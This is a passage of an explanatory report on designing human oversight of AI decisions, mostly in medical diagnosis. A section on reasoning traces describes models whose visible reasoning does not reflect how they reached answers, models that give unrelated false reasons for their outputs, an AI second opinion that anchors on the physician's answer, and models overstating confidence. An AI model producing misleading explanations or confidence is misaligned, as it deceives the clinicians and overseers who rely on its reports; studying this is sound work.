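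This trial is better evidence for designing oversight than a simulated reading test, because the researchers followed what happened to real patients. But at least one person read every mammogram, so the trial does not show that AI could clear women without a human reader. It also can't separate the effect of the routing from the effect of the marks on the images.

In pooling, people and machines judge the same case independently, and a fixed rule combines their answers. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) tested this on 2,133 written cases in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*. They used 40,762 diagnoses from physicians and one per case from each of five language models. Each physician and model gave a ranked list of possible diagnoses. A program matched different names for the same disease, then scored each diagnosis by its place on the lists and by how accurate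 its source had been on other cases.

Groups that combined physicians and AI models made better diagnoses than single physicians, single models, or groups made up only of physicians or only of models. The five models together did better than 85% of the physicians, but adding even one physician improved the result, because people and models make different mistakes. An individual physician listed the right diagnosis in 30–38% of the cases where a model left it out, depending on the model, and the models listed it in 31–51% of the cases where a physician left it out.

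Physicians using a chatbot often fail to get this benefit because they must decide for themselves when to defer to it. In the pooled groups, no physician saw a model's answer, so none could anchor on it, and the program set the weights from past results. Pooling does not solve the problem of shared evidence, though. If all five models learned the same mistake from similar training data, their agreement is little more evidence than one model's answer. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Alex Moehring makes the related point that a slightly less accurate AI trained on information the person lacks may help the person more than the most accurate one.

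Pooling also takes a lot of physician time, because a physician has to work through every case without help. The models were from around 2024, and adding physicians helped the weakest models most, so the gain may be smaller with today's models. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* notes that the study used no real patients and covered diagnosis but not treatment. Pooling suits rare, hard cases where a mistake would be serious and a hospital would already ask for a second opinion.

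### When the machine is far ahead

Accuracy is a much weaker reason to give a person the final say if the machine is far more accurate than the reviewer. Microsoft described such a system, MAI-DxO, in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) and in an October 2026 paper in *Science*. Several AI agents act as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and argue about the diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that physicians were right 36% of the time with textbooks and internet searches and 22% without. On more ordinary emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

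These figures compare the system with physicians working separately, so they don't show how well a physician would check its answers, but the formula gives some idea. The system was wrong on 17% of the hard cases. Suppose a physician could correct 36% of those errors, the same share of cases she solves alone. This is probably generous, since the cases the system gets wrong are likely to be harder than average. She would then have to leave at least 92.6% of its right answers unchanged to avoid making the results worse. Because she would get 64% of all the cases wrong by herself, she could only do that by nearly always deferring to the system.

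The physicians were generalists, but specialists or teams would normally handle such cases, according to *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家. A specialist might correct more of the system's errors and overrule fewer of its correct answers. The cases were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that they did not establish what would happen to patients. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at a Boston hospital. For deciding who should have the final say, that study would be most useful if it also recorded what the system would have decided alone, because otherwise nobody will know whether the doctors' overrides helped.

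A hospital in this position could still use a generalist for what she does well, such as examining the patient and noticing errors in the record. She can then rerun the system with the new information, which gives her real influence on the diagnosis without having to diagnose better than the system from the same facts.

### Reasons that accuracy leaves out

Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that law, ethics or safety may rule out full automation, and that the useful comparison is then between a person using AI and a person working alone. But not all of these reasons require a person to approve every case.

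Legitimacy is the hardest consideration to measure. A defendant may feel that only a judge, who holds public office and has listened to him, has the right to send him to jail, however accurate a risk score is. One could reply that a judge who approves every recommendation gives him only the appearance of a human decision, and that a legislature could make an algorithm legitimate by openly approving it and its thresholds. But a legislature can't foresee every defendant's circumstances, and a judge can respond to ones that no rule mentions. This discretion leads to worse decisions where, as in the mid-Atlantic city, most judges who override an algorithm do worse than it would. A society may reasonably accept worse decisions for the sake of being judged by people, but it should know how much worse they are.

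People also need to be able to contest a decision. A family refused welfare may know that the office's figure for their income is out of date, and somebody must have the power to hear this and change the result. This is a strong argument for human review on appeal, but a weaker one for having an official approve every case before the family has said anything. On appeal, the family brings evidence the machine lacked, and errors are probably more common in appealed cases, so overrides are more likely to be right. But a right of appeal doesn't help people who don't know that a machine was involved or who can't face the paperwork. An office that relies on appeals therefore has to tell people about them, and should check some uncontested refusals.

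A machine that is wrong 5% of the time on average can do much worse on occasion, such as when a software update scrambles the laboratory results. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of all errors and wrongly changes 5% of right answers. When the machine's error rate is 5%, she adds a net total of about 22 mistakes per 1,000 cases. If a fault raises the error rate to 40%, she prevents a net total of 170 per 1,000. If all mistakes are equally bad, she is worth having only if such faults affect more than about 12% of cases. Faults in a good machine will be rarer than that, but she may still be worth having because one disaster may matter more than hundreds of small mistakes.

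Automatic alarms could provide the same protection for less money, for example by stopping the system when it suddenly diagnoses twice as much pneumonia as usual. They would not catch a fault that affects only a few patients, and some harm may happen before they go off. But a reviewer may fail too, because she has become complacent or, like Bainbridge's plant operators, lost the skill to take over. An organisation that keeps people for emergencies therefore has to give them regular cases to decide without the machine.

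The last reason to give a person the final say is that many people want a human being to be responsible for a decision that can ruin a life. But by Sterz and colleagues' account, a doctor who lacks the power or knowledge to decide otherwise is not responsible, even if she signs off on the decision. The manager who bought the system and set the routing rule and the doctors' workload has far more control than such a doctor over how many patients are harmed, and can answer for that harm whether or not a doctor approves each case.

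## Choosing when the reviewer sees the machine's answer

An organisation that gives a person the final say also has to choose when she sees the machine's answer. Many systems show it straight away, next to the case. A hospital could instead ask the doctor to record her own diagnosis first, hide the system's answer until she asks for it, or delay it for half a minute. All three are forms of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they accept an answer. Doctors used the idea before AI, for example in checklists and in planned pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

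A doctor who makes her own diagnosis before seeing the system's should be less influenced by it, because she has to read the record before "pneumonia" can affect what she looks for. She may then find the nurse's note about the swollen calf. She can also compare her diagnosis with the system's and take a second look at the case if they differ. But people find it hard to reverse a decision they have made, so she may keep a wrong diagnosis when the system has the right one.

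The other two alternatives require less of the reviewer. If she sees the answer only on request, the system cannot correct her when she is confident and wrong, because she won't ask for it. A delay gives her time to think, but she can use that time for something else.

### Fewer machine errors accepted, but no gain in overall accuracy

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared all three alternatives with showing the answer immediately. They asked 199 online workers to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each photograph of a meal and replace it with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements with a short explanation, but it missed the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient.

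| | No AI | AI's answer at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who got the ingredient right, but people in the forcing groups still did much worse than people without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no sign that judging before seeing the AI's answer worked better than a 30-second wait.

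Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that people also rejected more of the AI's right answers. The averages imply that forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. Forcing improves overall accuracy only if

e × gain when the machine is wrong > (1 − e) × loss when it is right

where e is the machine error rate. With these figures, the machine would have to be wrong more than about 21% of the time. The 5-point loss could be due to chance, so this threshold is very rough, but many systems in use are wrong far less often than that.

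Experts show a similar trade-off. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven radiologists saw an AI's results together with the X-ray, and eight recorded their own findings first. On the findings that radiologists are most likely to agree about, those who judged first were right more often when the AI was wrong (66%, against 62%) and less often when it was right (94%, against 96%). Taken at face value, these figures mean that judging first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. The AI was wrong on only 6% of all findings. With so few radiologists, the differences could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign of an overall gain from judging first.

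One reason is that the radiologists who judged first changed their minds in only 5% of the cases where they and the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists were almost as reluctant to change their answers. They kept their own answer 86% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, but switched only 10% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right. A reviewer like this catches many of the AI's errors, but the hospital gets little benefit from the AI.

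Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because sceptical people both dislike such systems and check them carefully. On average, people liked the forcing designs only slightly less than the others (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78, a difference that could be due to chance), but they found them more complex.

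The benefits also depended on how much people enjoy demanding thinking, which psychologists call need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who chose the best possible replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy such thinking. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups got much better at the easier step of finding the right ingredient. The people who gained most trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones, while the others had no clear preference. If a hospital makes such a design optional, the doctors who would benefit most may therefore not choose it.

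### A heart-sound AI that gradually failed

In those experiments the AI was equally reliable throughout. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether making their own judgment first helps doctors when a good system begins to fail. The 48 participants were 18 final-year medical students, 19 doctors still in training and 11 experienced doctors. Each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal.

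The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. In fact it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Half the participants saw the AI's label before they heard each recording. The other half gave their own answer, saw the label and could then change their mind.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten recordings to 58% in the last. Judging first did not prevent the decline. In the last block, participants who judged before seeing the AI's label were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the label first. Yet the initial answers of those who judged first were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning. They could still classify the recordings, but they gave up right answers after seeing the label.

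The study is stronger evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm. The 12.5-point gap in the last block has a margin of error of about 14 points, estimated from the variation in individual scores. In that block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong, so the effect of the mismatch can't be separated from the effect of the AI's errors.

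Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did (37.5%), and those who had judged first were no more likely to have noticed. This is surprising because they could compare their own judgments with the AI's answers. A doctor who is right 75% of the time alone would disagree with the AI on about three of the first ten recordings and seven or eight of the last ten.

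But a disagreement shows only that the doctor or the AI is wrong. If she believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, she should conclude that it is right in 89% of their disagreements. After many disagreements, she may decide that she is getting worse at the task. Her mistake is to keep believing the 96% figure the researchers gave her.

Schlicker and colleagues offer a similar explanation. Participants' confidence in their own first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, so they may have doubted themselves rather than the AI. This would make a failing system especially hard to notice. According to *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people who get no feedback can still judge an AI by comparing its advice with answers they are sure of. A doctor who has lost confidence has fewer of these answers to compare with the AI's advice.

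The evidence for this explanation is thin, and the researchers call it tentative. By the last block, participants' confidence in their final answers and their trust in the AI had fallen by about the same amount, from 3.4 to 3.0 on five-point scales. Confidence fell "sooner" in the sense that its drop was statistically detectable by the third block, while the drop in trust was detectable only by the fourth. But participants rated their confidence on every recording and their trust only after every fifth, so a fall in trust would have been harder to detect even if both had fallen together.

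*Designing AI-Based Work Processes* reports a more favourable result. Physicians in its experiment diagnosed best when they received AI advice after making their own diagnosis, and worst when they had no advice. Those who judged first were also better at telling right advice from wrong. The paper attributes this to their reading the clinical information more thoroughly and engaging more with the AI's reasons.

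That may explain the difference between the two experiments. A physician who disagrees with a written argument can look for the step where it goes wrong, but Schlicker's participants saw only the word "normal" or "abnormal". Judging first may therefore work better with systems that give their reasoning than with systems that give only a label. But the physicians also had to think aloud, which could have made them more careful than they would be on a ward.

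### A chatbot as first or second opinion

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared showing physicians a language model's analysis before and after they gave their own answers. In the trial, 70 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. One group saw the analysis from a specially instructed version of GPT-4 before answering. The other group first answered using ordinary medical references, then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It replied with its own analysis and a table of agreements and disagreements, and the physicians could then revise their answers.

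Physicians averaged 85% when they used the AI as a first opinion and 82% when they used it as a second opinion, a difference that could be due to chance. Both averages were higher than the 75% that the second-opinion group scored before seeing the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that matter most for treatment, the first-opinion group scored 8.9 points higher than the second-opinion group.

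This supports showing the AI's answer first only if that answer is usually good. The AI alone scored 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians who anchored on its answers mostly benefited. The trial cannot show which order would better protect physicians from a wrong diagnosis. Even with this system, seeing its second opinion lowered physicians' scores for diagnosis and next steps in 12 of 146 cases, though it raised them in 52.

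The trial also found that the AI's second opinions were not reliably independent. The researchers had instructed the system to analyse each case before considering the physician's diagnoses, but it apparently anchored on them. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first.

When such a system agrees with a doctor who suspects pneumonia, she has little more evidence than before. A hospital can avoid this by having the system save its answer before it receives hers. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* similarly suggests that the clinician and the model each record a preliminary judgment before sharing a diagnosis, but presents this as an idea that still needs testing.

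### When judging first is worth the time

In Fogliato's study, radiologists took no longer when they judged a case before seeing the machine's answer. In Everett's study, among physicians who followed the instructions, those who judged first took 92 seconds longer per case, or about 15%. That would add almost 26 hours over 1,000 cases.

When people are in a hurry, taking the time to judge before seeing the AI's answer may change which errors they make without reducing the total. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave 316 online participants logic puzzles about which medicine to prescribe to sick aliens. Under time pressure, those who saw the AI's answer first were faster and accepted more of its bad advice than those who judged first, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. People who over-relied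 on the AI in the first half of the task also tended to do so in the second. An organisation could therefore save time by asking only people who habitually over-rely on the AI to judge first.

If accuracy is the only concern, judging the case before seeing the machine's answer makes most sense when the reviewer is good at the task and the machine is often wrong, as may be true of a new system or of patients for whom it is known to do badly. It also makes sense when accepting a machine error does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer. In the emergency department, a doctor might write down her diagnosis first for every patient with chest pain but not for those with sprained ankles.

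The hospital also has to decide what happens when doctor and machine disagree. In Fogliato's study, radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer were less likely to want a colleague's opinion about a disagreement, perhaps because they had already made up their minds. If certain disagreements went to a second doctor automatically, getting a second opinion would not depend on whether the first doctor wanted one. The second doctor should give her own answer before seeing either of the others.

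A hospital may also want doctors to judge first so that they keep their skills. The evidence that this works is indirect and comes mostly from people learning new tasks. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 61% of participants with an AI assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers. They later did worse without it than they had before the experiment, and worse than people who had used it for hints or not at all. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have differed in other ways, though the groups had started with similar scores. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) adds some experimental support. Feedback that prompted learners to reflect on their own thinking led them to rely on the AI for fewer answers and to do better afterwards without it, while a reward had neither effect.

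None of this proves that a radiologist with ten years' experience will stay sharper by judging before seeing the machine's answer. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* lists how the two orders affect doctors' own reasoning among the questions researchers still have to test. But judging first would at least give doctors some of the unaided practice they need to take over when the system fails.

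Judging first also records what the doctor thought before the machine could influence her, which merely delaying the machine's answer does not. These records can reveal a drop in the system's accuracy that individual doctors miss. Suppose doctors record 200 independent judgments a month and normally disagree with the system on 60 of them. If its accuracy fell as it did between Schlicker's first two blocks, disagreements would rise to about 90. A doctor who sees ten cases would disagree on four or five instead of three, which she couldn't tell from chance, but a manager who sees all 200 would have good reason to investigate.

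The hospital can have doctors judge first in only one case in ten, picked at random. This cuts the extra time from 26 hours per 1,000 cases to less than three, and doctors still get regular practice. The software has to lock each first judgment before it reveals the machine's answer, or doctors in a hurry will enter their judgment afterwards to match that answer.

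## Showing the reviewer the machine's reasoning and confidence

If the hospital shows the doctor the system's answer, it must also decide what to show with it. The screen might show only the word "pneumonia", or add the system's reasons, the evidence against the diagnosis, or a figure such as "92% confident". Designers often add reasons, hoping that a reviewer will notice bad ones. Experiments support this hope only under some conditions, mainly when the reasons make an answer quicker to check than to work out.

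### When checking is easier than solving

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) illustrates this condition with a maze. If an AI reports that the maze has a way out, a person has to believe it or solve the maze herself. If the AI also draws its route, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Most explanations that researchers have tested instead show what influenced the AI. For example, an explanation might highlight the words that led the AI to call a hotel review fake, but this doesn't tell the reader whether the review is fake.

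Fok and Weld list 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. The explanation let people verify the answer in only five of them, and only in those five did explanations clearly help people and AI together do better than either alone. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were published, which may have influenced their decisions. They also point out that some answers are easier to verify than others. A clear route proves that a maze has an exit, but a route that hits a wall doesn't prove that it has none. Similarly, the doctor can confirm the shadow by opening the X-ray, but no list of true findings can show her that nothing in the record points to a clot.

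Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea with mazes. In their first study, 340 online workers had help from a simulated AI that named the wrong exit for a fifth of the mazes. Half the workers also saw the AI's route highlighted. In small and medium mazes, seeing the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In large ones, which were hard to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and were more accurate overall. Written directions ("left, up, right") worked less well than the highlighted line because people had to trace them through the maze word by word.

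Errors were unusually easy to see in these mazes because every wrong exit came with a route that went through a wall. The paragraph under "pneumonia" has no fault that is so easy to see. A page of reasoning is also more like the written directions than like the highlighted line.

When checking an AI's explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, people tend to accept more of the AI's answers, right or wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) recruited 1,626 online workers to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the workers. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 82% for people alone, 84% for the AI alone, 89% for people who saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% for people who also saw an explanation.

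That average combines two opposite effects on the beer reviews and the logic questions, where an explanation of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, an explanation helped even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot those errors themselves.

Explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased system either. The Hospitalist describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. All of them saw an AI's predictions for some cases, and about half also saw explanations. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), an ordinary AI with explanations raised the clinicians' accuracy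 by 4.4 percentage points. A systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points, and explanations did not reverse the loss. Even with a good AI, explanations may add little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, cites a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas that had influenced the AI raised it only to 88.5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

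Newer evidence, however, shows that a good written argument can help people find an AI's errors, at least when the question contains everything they need to check the argument. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also used law school admission questions, but with explanations written by a language model. People who read them were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. People who read the model's explanations agreed with 89% of the AI's right answers and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, the best result on both measures, though they still left more than half of the wrong answers uncorrected.

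### Which errors readers notice in a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested which errors people notice in these traces. They showed each of 800 online workers one example, consisting of a picture, a short social situation, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the reasoning behind that verdict. The workers said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how far they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgments.

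The researchers started with traces they had checked for errors. They left some unchanged and put one kind of error into each of the others, by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

| Trace | Readers who reported an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
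| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The 15.5% are false alarms, which make the figure for omissions even less reassuring. If 50 of 1,000 traces left out something important, readers would flag about 20 of them at these rates, along with 147 of the 950 sound ones. Omissions are harder to notice than contradictions or invented details because the reader has to know what should have been there. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common error in untampered explanations from six current models.

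People who missed an error agreed with the verdict and trusted the system about as much as people whose trace had no error. People who reported an error trusted the system much less (1.99, compared with 3.12 for those who missed it). People were less likely to report an error if they agreed with the verdict. This is a correlation, so agreement may have made them read less carefully, or finding an error may have made them less likely to agree.

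Park and colleagues also randomly varied the wording of the traces, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in some and "clearly" and "definitely" in others. Readers reported an error in 50% of the hedged traces, 47% of the neutral ones and 41% of the confident ones. Trust hardly changed (2.56, 2.70 and 2.70). The error-report percentages seem to include traces without errors, so part of the drop may reflect fewer false alarms. But the effect was clearest for omissions, which readers already found hardest to notice.

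A doctor would probably do better than these workers on a medical trace, because she knows what a full account of chest pain should cover. People also disagree about moral questions, and some readers may have thought a missing step too obvious to state. On the other hand, the researchers asked everyone directly whether there was an error, and no one asks a doctor that on a night shift. Each person saw only one trace, so the study cannot show how well people would read traces after seeing a hundred of them.

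The layout of a trace matters too, and reviewers may not choose the best one. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed the same solutions in six formats to 50 people recruited in university classes. With plain numbered steps, readers found the faulty step 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% of correct traces. The most popular format, a plan followed by its execution, did worse on both (57.1% and 19.2%). Each percentage seems to rest on only about two dozen answers. The traces had about four steps, and the errors were wrong sums or false premises, so the 95.5% doesn't cover omissions or the much longer traces that current models write.

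### Reading a long trace

In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users how they look for errors in long traces. Some began with the plan, while others went to the key assumptions or looked for repetition as a sign that the model was having difficulty. They complained that traces were too long and that they could not connect conclusions to premises when the text kept revising earlier steps. Several checked claims with a web search or their own knowledge, because the trace gave them nothing to check against.

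The researchers then built a tool that draws a trace as a diagram, links each step to the ones it depends on, and marks suspected errors in red. It checks factual claims against web sources and uses a logic program to test whether each step follows from its premises. Sixteen people tried it on two traces and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate wrong steps. One trace was about how many times a baseball player had batted in the 1977 season. One participant followed the links back from the answer and found that an early step had given statistics with the remark "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated them as established fact without new evidence, so a reader who skipped to the end would not have seen the doubt.

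Nobody in this study did the same task with plain text, so the ratings don't show that the tool helped people find more errors. In a test on 13 traces, the tool automatically marked 80% of the wrong steps, but only 31% of the steps it marked were wrong. A simpler method, asking GPT-5 about each sentence, caught 66% of the wrong steps, and 43% of the steps it marked were wrong. A reviewer using the tool would have to dismiss about seven of every ten warnings and might well learn to ignore them all.

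Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, did compare a full trace with other displays. They gave 125 high school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve, and asked whether an AI's answers were right. Half of the answers were wrong. Each group of 25 saw a different display:

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
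|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their results for the full trace don't support this, because the full trace raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and didn't raise acceptance of wrong ones. The conclusion fits their results for the one-sided argument better. The display with arguments on both sides was the only one that noticeably raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, but each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so a difference of seven points could easily be chance.

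The best display also depends on how often the machine is wrong. When people saw arguments for and against an answer instead of the full trace, they rejected about seven more of every hundred wrong answers, but also about seven more of every hundred right ones. If the machine is wrong in 5% of cases, the extra rejections would include far more right answers than wrong ones. That may still be worthwhile if rejecting an answer only sends the case to a colleague.

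Long reasoning can also lead reviewers to neglect what they know and the machine does not. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) compared showing people no reasoning, brief reasoning and extensive reasoning, and found that showing reasoning increased trust in the AI but led people to make less use of knowledge only they had. A doctor who has noticed the swollen calf might disregard it after reading the machine's full and orderly case for pneumonia.

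### Why a convincing trace may not show what produced the answer

A reader who checks a trace for errors also needs to know whether it accurately describes how the model reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. If it doesn't, she can find every step sound and still know little about why the system chose "pneumonia".

The way developers train these models is one reason to doubt the reasoning they display. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that prominent published methods mostly reward a model for a correct final answer, without checking the steps. Such training favours text that helps the model reach the correct answer, even if that text is not a valid argument for it.

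Puduppully and colleagues tested how often right answers come with invalid reasoning traces by training small models on artificial school maths problems in which a program can check every step. On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always came with valid traces, but on the hardest problems, which were longer than any in training, 31.6% of right answers came with invalid ones. More than half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and went wrong only by using quantities that the problem did not call for, an error a hurried reader would miss. The models were tiny by today's standards, and an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model worked out the answer in some other way. But the result suggests that a hospital should be most careful about traces for unusual patients, even if checks on traces for ordinary patients have gone well.

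A model may also keep producing reasoning after its answer is settled. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used the internal activity of nine openly available models to estimate when each had reached its answer, and compared this with when the answer appeared in the trace. The two points often differed, most commonly because the model continued to produce reasoning after the answer had formed. A doctor who reads in this later text that the system "considered" a clot and ruled it out may be reading about a comparison that had no effect on the diagnosis.

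Reasoning traces can still affect a model's answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three open models. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models normally included Einstein almost every time, but they usually omitted him when the researchers inserted a reason to leave him out. Across 50 such questions, the expected name appeared in over 99% of normal lists but in only 7–44% of lists after the insertion.

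The researchers then asked the models why the name was missing. When the inserted reason was outrageous (hatred of humans), only 1–18% of replies mentioned it, depending on the model. When the reason was mild, 14–71% did. The other replies gave unrelated reasons, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. Listing famous names is very different from diagnosis, and in real systems no researcher inserts sentences into the trace. But a doctor who asks a chatbot "why didn't you mention a clot?" should treat the reply as new text to check, not as a record of why the model left it out.

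Readers can't easily tell the difference. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, and for only 56.5% of the actual traces. Many commercial systems show users a summary instead of the trace itself, which adds another step where information can be lost. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so a trace may leave out more of the model's reasoning than it used to.

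A reviewer can still use a trace as a list of claims to check. For example, they can check whether an X-ray has the shadow described in the trace, whatever role the shadow played in the system's answer. Faithfulness matters more when someone wants to predict how the system will treat the next patient, or reads an AI agent's logs to find out why it took an action.

### Confidence figures and hedged wording

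A figure such as "92% confident" is quicker to read than an argument, and in Bansal's experiments it helped as much. It is useful only if it is well calibrated, meaning that about 92 of every 100 answers marked "92%" are right. Xiong and others, cited by Palod and colleagues, found that language models asked to state their confidence often overstate it, particularly on specialised subjects.

Some people turn the AI's stated confidence into a rule. Of the 90 participants who told Bansal and colleagues that they had used it, about a quarter described a cut-off, usually above 80%, below which they stopped trusting the AI. Such a rule does harm whether the stated confidence is too high or too low. Suppose a doctor accepts anything marked 90% or more without checking, and the system marks 600 diagnoses "95%". She accepts 30 wrong diagnoses if that figure is accurate, but 90 if the system is right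 only 85% of the time. If the system instead marks them "70%" but is right on 95% of them, she reviews all 600. If she then corrects half of the 30 errors but changes 5% of the right answers, she removes 15 errors and adds about 28.

A cut-off of 80% or 90% is also far too low for high-stakes decisions. In the earlier example, where a check cost €20 and an uncorrected error cost €10,000, checking was worth the cost to the organisation whenever the chance of error was above about 0.33%, so even a "99% confident" output would need checking.

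Good calibration on average can hide bad calibration for some patients. Suppose a system gives every diagnosis 95% confidence, and one patient in ten has both a fever and chest pain. If the system is right for 77% of those patients and 97% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 95%. A hospital should therefore compare stated confidence with outcomes separately for the groups in which errors would be most dangerous.

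Even an accurate confidence figure is of limited use to someone who can't judge the case herself. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and others in which confidence scores led people to trust an AI more when trust was warranted. The scores did not improve people's decisions, because they could not tell which of the answers with the same score were wrong. In the 2026 study of law school questions, people who saw the AI's probabilities were right 47% of the time, no better than those who saw only its answer. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists with years of training also combined an AI's probabilities badly with their own judgment.

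Words can partly replace numbers in showing a model's confidence. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a language model's answer when it contains a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". This helps only if the doubt appears more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Otherwise it makes people reject right and wrong answers alike, as any general warning to be sceptical does. Park and colleagues assigned their hedges at random, so a "perhaps" in their traces was unrelated to whether there was an error. In ordinary use, they found words of certainty in roughly 35–50% of models' explanations and words of doubt in 24–48%. A hospital can avoid depending on a model's style by removing such words and showing how often the system has been right on similar cases.

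### What a reviewable output should contain

For the man with the swollen calf, an output that the doctor could check in a minute or two might contain the following.

| Content | What the doctor would see | Error it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Claims linked to the record | "Faint shadow, right lung", which opens the X-ray | A finding that is invented or misread |
| Sources for medical rules | The relevant passage of a guideline | A rule that is out of date or does not apply |
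| The strongest alternative | "Blood clot: would also explain the pain and breathlessness" | A one-sided argument |
| Missing data | "Not used: nurse's note, 13:40. Not done: scan for clots" | An omission |
| Tested accuracy | How often the system was right for patients with chest pain and fever | Misplaced confidence |

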